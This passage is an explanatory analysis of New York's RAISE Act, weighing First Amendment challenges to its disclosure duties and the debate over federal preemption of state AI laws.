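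New York would rely on *Zauderer* (1985), in which the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services. The Second Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in New York, has read *Zauderer* broadly. In 2001 it upheld a Vermont law requiring labels on products containing mercury, even though the law aimed to protect the environment, not to prevent deception.

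The objection is stronger against some duties than others. An incident report tells a regulator what happened and when, so it is closer to a mercury label than to an opinion about hate speech. The summary of test results in a transparency report is also mostly factual. The safety framework is the most vulnerable to the objection, because the company has to set out its judgments about which risks are serious. New York's answer is that each company makes those judgments itself and the state does not dictate a message. That answer is persuasive but incomplete, since the social media companies could also write their own definitions.

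A developer that defeated the framework requirement in court might still be bound by the ban on false statements, because the First Amendment does not protect commercial fraud. James's power to punish false statements about safety testing is therefore more secure than her power to compel disclosure.

### Should states regulate AI at all?

Supporters of preemption argue that AI is a national market and that complying with 50 sets of rules would be slow and expensive, particularly for small companies without large legal teams. They also worry about competition with China. And they argue that if developers everywhere follow the strictest large state's rules, lawmakers in Albany or Sacramento in effect set policy for people in Ohio, who never voted for them.

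On 25 November 2025, James and 35 other attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders to oppose a ban on state AI laws. They cited AI scams and chatbots that have harmful conversations with children, and argued that states can respond to a new technology faster than Congress. James has an interest in this dispute, since preemption would take away some of her powers. But Republicans signed the letter even though their party's president wanted the ban, so it was probably more than a defense of New York's laws.

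The complaint about 50 different rules is a weak objection to the current RAISE Act, which copies much of California's law and exempts small companies from its penalties. It would be stronger if New York passed the RAISE Act 2.0 and other states chose different limits. The attorneys general are most convincing about fraud and harm to children, where their offices have long experience. Catastrophic risk is better suited to national rules, because an attack made possible by one model could kill people in any state and federal agencies have the classified information needed to judge the risk.

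That does not make it wise to suspend state laws before a federal replacement is working. The House draft does offer a replacement, with audits that would go further than anything the RAISE Act requires. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also preempt state laws for three years, which is a long time in this industry. Congress could avoid the problem by setting a national minimum and letting states enforce it or go further, as it has done in some environmental and consumer laws.
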